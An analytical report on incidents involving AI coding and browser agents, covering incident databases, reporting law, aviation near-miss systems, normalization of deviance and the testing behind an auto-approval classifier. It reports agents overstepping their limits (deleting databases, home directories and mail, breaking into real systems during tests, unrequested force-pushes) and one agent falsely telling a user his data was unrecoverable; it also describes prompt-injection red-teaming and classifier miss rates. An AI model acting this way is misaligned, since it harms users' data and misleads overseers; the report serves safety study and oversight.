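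*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer also sells security products for agents, searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Most of the records describe vulnerabilities or research demonstrations. Only 38 are accidents in which there was no attacker and a generative AI system took the action itself, and 34 of those did real harm.

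Zhong and colleagues had found 158 confirmed incidents of file misuse alone, mostly on GitHub. The two groups used different definitions, but the gap between their counts suggests that a broad registry can miss many accidents that people have already described publicly.

| Collection | What it counts | Number | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | File misuse by agents, including unexploited weaknesses | 290 | GitHub issues |
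| METR | Agents acting against users' intentions | 44 | System cards and METR's own tests |
| Cyera | Damage by agents without an attacker | 188 | Incident databases, research and press |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent failures, attacks and vulnerabilities | 487 | 17 kinds of public source |

### How an accident gets into the record

An accident can be reported only if someone notices it. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell who noticed the harm, the user noticed it immediately in 83% and later in 10%, while only security researchers noticed it in the other 8%. The true share of harm that users miss could be much larger, because the study can't include cases that nobody noticed.

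A user who does notice can open a GitHub issue, which the vendor's engineers may read, but must then describe in public what happened to their files, and perhaps to their employer's. The AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and researchers, accepts reports about any kind of AI from anyone. It covers both harm and near harm, and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage reports, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead searches reputable news media, so it will not include incidents that no journalist writes about, such as a deleted folder.

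The number of new entries in an incident database is a poor measure of how much has gone wrong recently. The AI Incident Database added 109 incident IDs between February and April 2026, but some of the events were older (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). If the editors worked through a backlog one month, the count would rise even if nothing new had gone wrong.

Vendors can see more than the public. The example of the deleted branches came from Anthropic's internal log of overreach, and the company's system cards describe other cases. A vendor's automatic monitoring can also catch harm that the user overlooks, but it misses some incidents. In generative AI cloud services, people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents, according to research that Sidhu and colleagues cite. Those incidents mostly involved keeping a service running, and an agent that misunderstands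 a request is probably harder to detect automatically than a service that stops responding.

### Why the counts give no accident rate

An accident rate needs the number of accidents and the number of sessions in which one could have happened. The public collections have an incomplete version of the first number and nothing for the second. Invented figures show how misleading this can be:

| | Sessions | Accidents per session | Accidents | Share reported | Reports |
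|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Later year, far more use | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Later year, less interest in reporting | 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 8 |

In the second row, reports have risen fivefold even though agents have become twice as safe per session. In the third, agents have become twice as dangerous, but reports have fallen because people no longer think a deleted folder is worth posting about. Both changes are plausible, since agent use has grown quickly and stories about lost databases attract less attention as they become more common.

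The people who report incidents are also unusual. Kumar and colleagues found that a single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis. Excluding those records raised the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. They also note that people tend not to report safeguards that worked.

In their data, real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about agents that needed approval. This difference reflects how people found the cases, not how well permission prompts work. The approval group has just 25 records, and 23 of them are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone. The other two came from real use, and both involved harm.

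Vendors could calculate an accident rate, because they know how many sessions they serve. Anthropic's comparison of harm in manual and auto mode came closest, but it covered only flagged sessions. A random sample of all sessions, from users who had agreed to share their data, would be far more informative. The sample would need to be large if accidents are rare. At one accident in 10,000 sessions, a sample of 100,000 sessions would contain about ten accidents.

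### Would the law require a report?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed reporting rules. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an event is a "serious incident" under the Act only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. Under Article 73, companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents.

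Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes draft guidance that would require reporting even when the harm is indirect, such as when a wrong medical analysis causes harm only through a doctor's later decision. By the same reasoning, a user's approval of an agent's command probably would not exempt the vendor from reporting the resulting harm.

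But Article 73 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for them. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties and gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a narrower postponement, covering only the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Even then, the reporting duty would have little effect until the definition applies.

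Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. They can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they track incidents and report them "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. The July amendments also put the office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those systems seem to include Claude Code and Codex.

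California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

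An ordinary database deletion would almost certainly fall outside these reporting rules. Nobody died when PocketOS lost its bookings, the damage was far less than a billion dollars, and a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under European law. The Replit agent's false statement that Lemkin's data could not be recovered would not count in California either, because it misled a user rather than the model's developer.

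Other laws might still apply. Under the EU's general data protection law, the accidental loss of personal data is a breach, and the company that lost it may have to notify a regulator. That company would be the agent's user, and its notice might not be included in any count of AI accidents. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That could cover a prompt injection flaw in a browser agent, but probably not an agent's error such as misquoting a tilde in a command.

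The state laws may not cover even the most serious known cases. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, because it is unclear whether the models deceived OpenAI or showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Establishing either may require the information that a report is supposed to provide. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the break-in was reportable in Europe, where OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but that future incidents may not be.

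### What aviation does with near misses

NASA has run American aviation's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report events that could have ended badly. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. It also warns people who can fix a particular hazard.

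The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the system but does not run it. Its rules forbid it from using a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the agency learns of the mistake another way.

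These near-miss reports are used to find hazards before they kill anyone, but they do not give an accident rate either. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA states that the reports cannot show how often events happen or establish a stable trend. Aviation's accident rates are based on the accidents that operators must report to investigators and the authorities' estimates of hours flown.

No widely adopted system of this kind exists for AI, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An independent body to receive reports would be the easiest part to copy. At present, Cursor users report problems to Cursor or post about them online. A mistake like the unquoted tilde could happen in any harness with access to a command line, so an independent body could warn every vendor after the first report.

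The protection for pilots who report mistakes would be harder to copy. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the regulator can promise not to take it away. A developer is more likely to fear an employer, an angry customer or public ridicule for leaving a token in a file. No regulator can grant immunity from those, though confidentiality would still help. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI companies combine and anonymise reports so that they are not punished for finding problems.

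The term "near miss" would also need a clearer definition. A dangerous command that auto mode blocks arguably counts as one, but some blocks may be false alarms, and there would be too many for anyone to read a report on each. Vendors could count blocks automatically and report only the unfamiliar kinds.

Agents are easier to investigate than pilots in one respect, because the harness can record every tool call. Investigators would not have to depend on anyone's memory or on the agent's own account of what it did. But the record may contain passwords, customer data and a company's source code, so anonymizing it takes much more than deleting names.

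METR wants independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by agents, more like aviation's accident inquiries than its near-miss reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these investigations should establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident happened and which safeguards were active.

### Pressure to disclose in late 2026

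Governments began to ask for this information directly. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would not volunteer, but the public may not see them.

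In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The agreement has no deadlines. The alerts could quickly warn the signatories of a dangerous flaw, but a user losing folders is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

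Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests.

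*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Complete answers might give the Commission a better count of serious incidents than any public collection has. To calculate a rate, it would also have to ask how much the agents had been running.

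## Is this a case of normalization of deviance?

No public accident rate exists for agents, so most people judge how risky they are from their own experience, which is usually uneventful. Several people who work with agents have compared this period with the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. They borrow the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan and often use it to mean getting used to a danger. Vaughan's theory is narrower and fits the companies that build agents better than the people who use them.

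### What Vaughan found at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket had failed and let hot gas through. A presidential commission found that O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights and that managers had launched despite objections from a contractor's engineers. The commission suggested that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly taken a risk. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, called this Russian roulette, because NASA kept flying after the previous flight had taken the same risk and survived.

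Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, says she began studying the launch as a case of misconduct and changed her mind. In the 13th month of her research, she discovered that the supposed violations she was examining had followed NASA's rules. For example, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching. The commission took this to mean the manager had ignored the restriction, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

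NASA's decisions about the O-rings followed the same five steps launch after launch. Engineers found damage that might signal danger, NASA officially acknowledged the danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The first acceptance set a numerical limit for tolerable damage, and a successful flight made it a precedent. Engineers compared new damage with what NASA had already accepted, so the limit gradually rose without anyone deciding to abandon it.

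Managers did not force these decisions on the engineers. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the earlier assessments themselves, and had believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. The evidence was also hard to interpret, because several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one, some damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent damage came to look routine.

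Vaughan adds two causes that lay outside the engineers' reasoning. The first is that tight budgets and schedules made compromises between cost and safety normal. The second is what she calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. At NASA, day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

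Vaughan warned in 1996 that NASA's system would produce another accident. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had struck it during launch. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that foam had come loose on earlier flights too, and that each safe return had strengthened the belief that it was not a threat. This is strong support for the theory, though both accidents happened at the same agency.

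Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the Challenger launch, disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint has some merit, because a theory about why people conform does not easily explain why he objected.

### Why people apply the theory to agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quoted and recommended in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has planted text in what they read. Companies still let a model's output trigger serious actions, and over time they drop human checks because "it worked last time". He says they confuse the absence of a successful attack with good security.

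Willison worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until an attack caused real economic harm. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, published in January 2026, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. He counted himself among those who ran agents "practically as root", with full control of the computer, and thought "oh, it's fine" each time nothing went wrong. The worst case he imagined was a worm that spreads by making hijacked agents add a planted instruction to software packages that other people then install.

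He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he had been wrong each time. A rare disaster can take years to happen, so these failures don't refute his warning. But if six months without an attack doesn't count against the prediction, the prediction isn't evidence of danger either.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, applied the idea of normalization of deviance to the people who approve agents' actions. In an interview for *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he compared them to emergency department staff, who answer every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones. He said reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay job, and soon a poor one.

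Brandwine would therefore use human approval sparingly. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Amazon instead forbids some destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges and generates narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity in the logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does.

Rehberger and Brandwine draw nearly opposite lessons from the theory of normalization of deviance. Rehberger treats the removal of human checks as a sign of drift, while Brandwine thinks the checks themselves decayed. Anthropic's experiment supports Brandwine on this point, because testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. But removing a check that has stopped working improves safety only if something better replaces it.

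Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They identify four mechanisms that they also see in AI. Their paper is about the development of advanced models, so applying the mechanisms to agents' permissions extends their argument.

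Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto the people who urge caution. At NASA, engineers who wanted to stop a launch eventually had to prove that it was unsafe. Something similar may happen when employees want agents with broad access and security teams have to justify each limit. Brandwine said that Amazon weighed the risk of untested software against "the risk of falling behind".

Past success gives false assurance when people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had an agent suggest which emails to delete and told it not to act without her approval. It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the instruction apparently dropped out of the text the model was working from, and the agent began deleting mail, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The weeks of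 good behaviour were evidence only of how the agent handled a small inbox.

Structural secrecy is also plausible, because a vendor can see failures across many customers' sessions while each customer sees only their own. Employers may not have complete records either. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% could audit every action.

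The fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, is a weaker match. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that America's aviation regulator nominally oversaw. AI companies likewise test their own products, and Anthropic commissioned the experiment that it used to justify auto mode. But outside oversight of agents' default permissions can't have eroded much, because there was little of it to begin with.

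Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented exhaustively. They acknowledge that these cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends in failure. Official inquiries would rarely examine an organisation that relaxed a rule and turned out to be right. Finding all four mechanisms at an AI company is therefore a reason to investigate the company, but weak evidence of how likely a disaster is.

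### Skipping permission prompts

Vaughan's account requires a standard, a known departure from it and a decision to accept that departure. Early coding agents had a fairly clear standard, which was to ask before taking risky actions. OpenAI's safety report for codex-1, the model in an early version of Codex, also listed two technical barriers to prompt injection. The model had no network access and could reach only a sandboxed container. Vendors also supplied exceptions to these restrictions, sometimes under names that made the danger clear.

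People also knew what could go wrong. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to point `$HOME`, which normally refers to the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, but then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

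The comparison starts to fail with the users' decisions. NASA's engineers reviewed the damage before each launch and thought they were safe. A developer can turn off permission prompts in seconds, and some of the best-known users of auto-approve did not think they were safe. Sam Altman had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after two hours because the agent "seems to really do reasonable things", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. He worried that failures might be catastrophic but so rare that people would gradually accept the risk.

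Altman and Willison both thought they were gambling, which is closer to Feynman's Russian roulette than to what Vaughan found at NASA. Two hours is also too short for standards to change gradually. Convenience is a simpler explanation for Altman's decision.

Some settings work like NASA's precedents. Clicking "don't ask again" once for a command can allow later, more dangerous uses of it that nobody has reviewed. Anthropic's decision to let users turn off the last prompt Claude Code shows before deleting the home directory may be another example, because it loosened a limit on a kind of accident that had already happened with other agents. How closely that decision resembles NASA's depends on what evidence Anthropic reviewed before making it.

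### Releasing browser agents with a known flaw

Browser agents fit the theory better because companies chose to release them knowing that attackers could hijack them. OpenAI's statement that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved closely resembles one NASA made before the first shuttle flight. A NASA document called "The Acceptable Risk Process" explained that some risks would remain after engineers had done everything possible, and that engineers had to decide whether to accept them. Feynman was astonished to find "acceptable risk" written on the booster charts. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other shuttle parts, where they showed that engineers had followed the procedure.

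Admitting that a risk remains is not a sign of recklessness. The danger at NASA was that the agency kept increasing the amount of damage it would accept.

Anthropic's published tests show the opposite trend. Before opening its Chrome extension to all paying users, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of about 1%, which may have reassured it as an undamaged flight after a repair reassured NASA's engineers. But Anthropic then adopted a harder test, on which the same model did badly and newer models did far better. NASA repeatedly postponed a permanent repair and accepted more erosion, whereas Anthropic made auto-approve the default only after its results had improved.

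OpenAI is harder to judge, because it relaxed its limits on downloads and logins without publishing attack success rates.

### Objections to the comparison

NASA had no settled limit for O-ring damage until its engineers first accepted some, so normalization of deviance can apply to agents even if they were too new to have a settled standard. Barkett and colleagues argue that in a new field, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That would give agents a standard to deviate from, but it makes the theory harder to test, because no default could then count as deviant. It is fairer to compare current practice with what each vendor used to recommend. In 2024 Anthropic told developers to run its computer-using model on an isolated machine and keep passwords away from it, and many people now run agents without either precaution.

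Agents also take very few irreversible actions, by Anthropic's estimate, whereas every shuttle launch put a whole crew at risk. Developers can therefore learn from many small failures, which NASA could not do with lost shuttles. This is a strong objection for ordinary coding, but people learn little about unrecoverable mistakes from recoverable ones. Someone who has often restored deleted files has no reason to feel safer about a stolen password, and version control would not stop Willison's worm from spreading to other people's computers.

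Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, but this doesn't necessarily rule out complacency, because people can watch closely and still misjudge what they see. NASA's engineers were attentive too. They inspected the O-rings after flights, and those who opposed the Challenger launch had previously caused a two-month delay. Columbia, launched just before Challenger, had been delayed seven times.

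Anthropic tested auto mode before making it the default, which is the best objection to calling this normalization of deviance. Testing does not rule out normalization, since NASA also analysed the damage before each launch, so the standard of comparison matters. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, although the prompts were originally meant to be read carefully. It therefore judged auto mode against a lower standard that had developed through years of habit, much as NASA compared new damage with damage it had already accepted.

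In this case, though, the lower baseline did not produce a worse result. Auto mode caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did, even early in their sessions, so Anthropic was replacing a safeguard that had never worked well for most people. Careful reviewers, however, may have lost protection if they accepted the new default.

### Other reasons people might relax

Several other explanations would also account for people giving agents more freedom. They differ in who would become less cautious and what would make those people cautious again.

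| Explanation | Who would relax | What would restore caution |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Organisations that have already accepted a similar risk | An outside review or a disaster |
| Learning from experience | People with good results, for similar tasks | A bad test result or a relevant failure |
| Familiarity | Frequent users, for the risks they know best | A new or frightening kind of accident |
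| Near-miss bias | People whose agents almost caused lasting harm | Realising how close the accident came |
| Automation complacency | Busy people supervising a reliable agent | Frequent, visible errors |
| Competition | Anyone whose rivals have relaxed, whatever they believe | Rules that bind the rivals too |

Learning explains why many developers relax limits selectively, letting agents write code in familiar areas but keeping them away from production systems. Learning does not explain a rule that allows every Python script, because no one has experience with every possible script. To distinguish learning from normalization in companies' policies, Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether changes follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or competitive events, which would indicate normalization. Both can precede the same change, however, because a company under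 pressure from a rival may also run a genuine safety test before it relaxes a limit.

Familiarity can reduce fear without any new evidence of safety. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed surveys in which people feared a hazard more if it seemed dreadful, new or poorly understood. This could explain why people worry more about giving an agent their bank card than their code, since losing money is easy to dread and deleted files soon become a familiar nuisance. But payments are also harder to reverse, so the greater fear may be justified.

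People often treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to rate the manager of a spacecraft project. When the mission had escaped failure by luck, people rated the manager much more like one whose mission had succeeded than one whose mission had failed. Jason Lemkin may have reacted the same way after Replit's agent deleted his database, since he recovered the data and kept using the agent, but Replit's later fix also gave him a sound reason to stay. To measure near-miss bias in agent users, researchers would need to compare users who had a lucky escape with users who had no accident, on a product that had not changed.

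Automation complacency means checking a system less carefully because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, people monitored an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. They missed more failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. If the same holds for agents, supervision will get worse as the agents improve. Complacency is consistent with the accounts of the developers who said they had stopped reading prompts after many harmless ones. It cannot fully explain the results of Anthropic's experiment, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

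Competition may lead people to give agents more access without changing their minds about the danger. A developer with a deadline, or a company whose rival ships features faster, can consider agents risky and still feel unable to wait. Most developers told Stack Overflow they were concerned about data security even as adoption grew quickly, which fits this explanation. Better information would help least if this explanation is correct, because the people involved already believe there is a risk.

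### Where the theory fits best

Vaughan's theory fits vendors best. They make formal release decisions, face commercial pressure and have information that outsiders lack, and each uneventful release makes the next easier to justify. But some of their conduct does not fit, including Anthropic's harder tests and OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that such incidents intensified concern about AI safety, alongside calls to slow development. NASA, by contrast, had come to treat O-ring damage as routine. However, public alarm did not delay Anthropic's new default.

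The broader idea of getting used to a danger fits individual users better than Vaughan's theory does. These users have no review board or official limit, and many never believed that full access was safe. Convenience, fatigue and deadlines explain much of their behaviour.

The distinction affects which remedies would help. Users who are tired or rushed need safeguards that work without their attention, such as sandboxes and backups. A vendor whose standards are drifting needs someone who can challenge its judgment. After Challenger, the presidential commission called for an independent safety office with authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the programmes still funded the local safety teams that oversaw them. According to Vaughan, NASA's internal safety organisation could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions.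 An outside evaluator of agents would need its own funding and the ability to run tests that the vendor had not chosen.

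## Did growing confidence follow the safety evidence?

Most users have never tested an agent's safety and have only their own record of using it, which is usually clean. Surgeons are in a similar position when an operation has gone well every time so far. A simple formula shows that such a record proves rather little, so the case for giving agents more access depends on tests, most of which appeared in 2026.

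### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every session has the same probability p of an accident and that no session affects another. The probability of one clean session is 1 − p, so the probability of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the accident rate is the value of p at which a run this good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and

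p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

A developer with 750 clean sessions can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above 3/750, or 0.4% per session. At a rate of 0.4%, which the clean record is just compatible with, the agent would have a 95% chance of causing at least one accident in the next 750 sessions.

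The bound is pessimistic, and the most likely rate is lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a bound in later decisions can backfire, and recommends combining the record with whatever else is known about the risk. Someone who initially thought every accident rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would conclude after 750 clean sessions that the next 750 had a 50% chance of including an accident. That initial assumption is unrealistic, because nobody would use an agent that caused accidents in half its sessions. A more realistic assumption gives a lower figure, but much of the reassurance then comes from the assumption and not from the developer's own sessions.

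Suppose the true rate is one accident in 100,000 sessions. A developer who runs five sessions a day would wait 55 years, on average, for an accident, while a million sessions a day would produce ten accidents daily. If the rate were ten times higher, there would be 100 accidents a day, yet 93% of developers with 750 sessions each would still have had none, compared with 99% at the lower rate, so a developer can hardly tell the two rates apart from personal experience. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 sessions without an accident. One developer would need more than a lifetime to run that many, but a vendor with a million sessions a day would see them in less than a day.

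### Why the accident rate changes

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule of three works only if the events are independent and their probability is constant, but agents don't meet either condition very well.

Evidence from an old model only partly applies to its replacement. A developer who has run 700 sessions with the old model and 50 with the new one has an upper bound of about 6% for the new model, counting only its own sessions. The older sessions are still relevant because the harness and the developer's habits have not changed, but it is hard to say how much weight they should get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

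The same mistake can do more damage when an agent has wider access. An agent that confuses two addresses while it can reach only test data wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, but one that has the password to a live database can wipe it. Hundreds of file-editing sessions without problems are therefore weak evidence that the agent's first session with a bank card or a customer's records will be safe.

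Attackers can suddenly make harmful sessions more common, and one attack may hit thousands of users in the same week, so their sessions are not independent. Attackers also have more reason to try as agents gain access to more valuable accounts. A model that had resisted about 99% of an earlier set of attacks did far worse when professionals wrote the attacks on Claude's browser extension.

A safety record may also look clean only because nobody has found the accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude had broken into real systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Those six runs were about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 96% chance of missing all of them.

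Even that review missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the company discovered only in August, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incident of similar severity. All four incidents happened in misconfigured tests of models running without their usual cyber safeguards, so they cannot be used to estimate the accident rate in ordinary coding. But they show that finding a rare failure can take a lot of searching, even for the company that holds the records.

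Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has had nothing as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

### The first error rates for auto mode

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it published the error rates of the mode's classifier. The most relevant test used 52 real cases of overreach from its employees' sessions. In each, the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

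Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For instance, a user might write "Clean up the PR", and the agent might try a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The classifier would allow this although the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

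The classifier did better in two other tests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees' agents.

The classifier's quick first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of real overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to about 0.4% of ordinary calls but raised the share of missed overreach by roughly ten percentage points. Constant interruptions would have driven many users back to skipping every check, however, and for them even the less cautious two-stage version was clearly better than no checks.

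### The tests behind the August default

Anthropic published much more evidence on 7 August, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its paid plans. It reported the experiment with 1,053 testers and described three accidents that auto mode had prevented inside the company. In one, an agent had tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. These cases show that the classifier stops some serious accidents, but they don't show how many it misses.

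The comparison of flagged sessions is closer to ordinary use. Of those sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the gap depends partly on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious unrequested harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would contain harm. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer unattended tasks look more suspicious, the share would be 2.4%. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe. Flagging could just as easily make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. The numbers of flagged and total sessions in each mode would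 settle this, but Anthropic published neither.

The grading may also have made manual approval look worse than it was. It classed an action as unrequested if the user had not explicitly asked for it, even if the user then approved it at a prompt. Many of those approvals were probably careless, but some may have been informed.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for safety, looked for attacks that the classifier would miss. Over two weeks, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old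 one had caught.

Misses fell from 12% to 7% across both sets of attacks. The result on the unseen attacks matters more, because it suggests the classifier had improved in general rather than just learning Apollo's examples. Anthropic warned that the 7% does not apply to real use, since Apollo had designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. It wrote 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. In each scenario, an agent encountered planted instructions to do something irreversible, such as leak sensitive data or commit financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review on.

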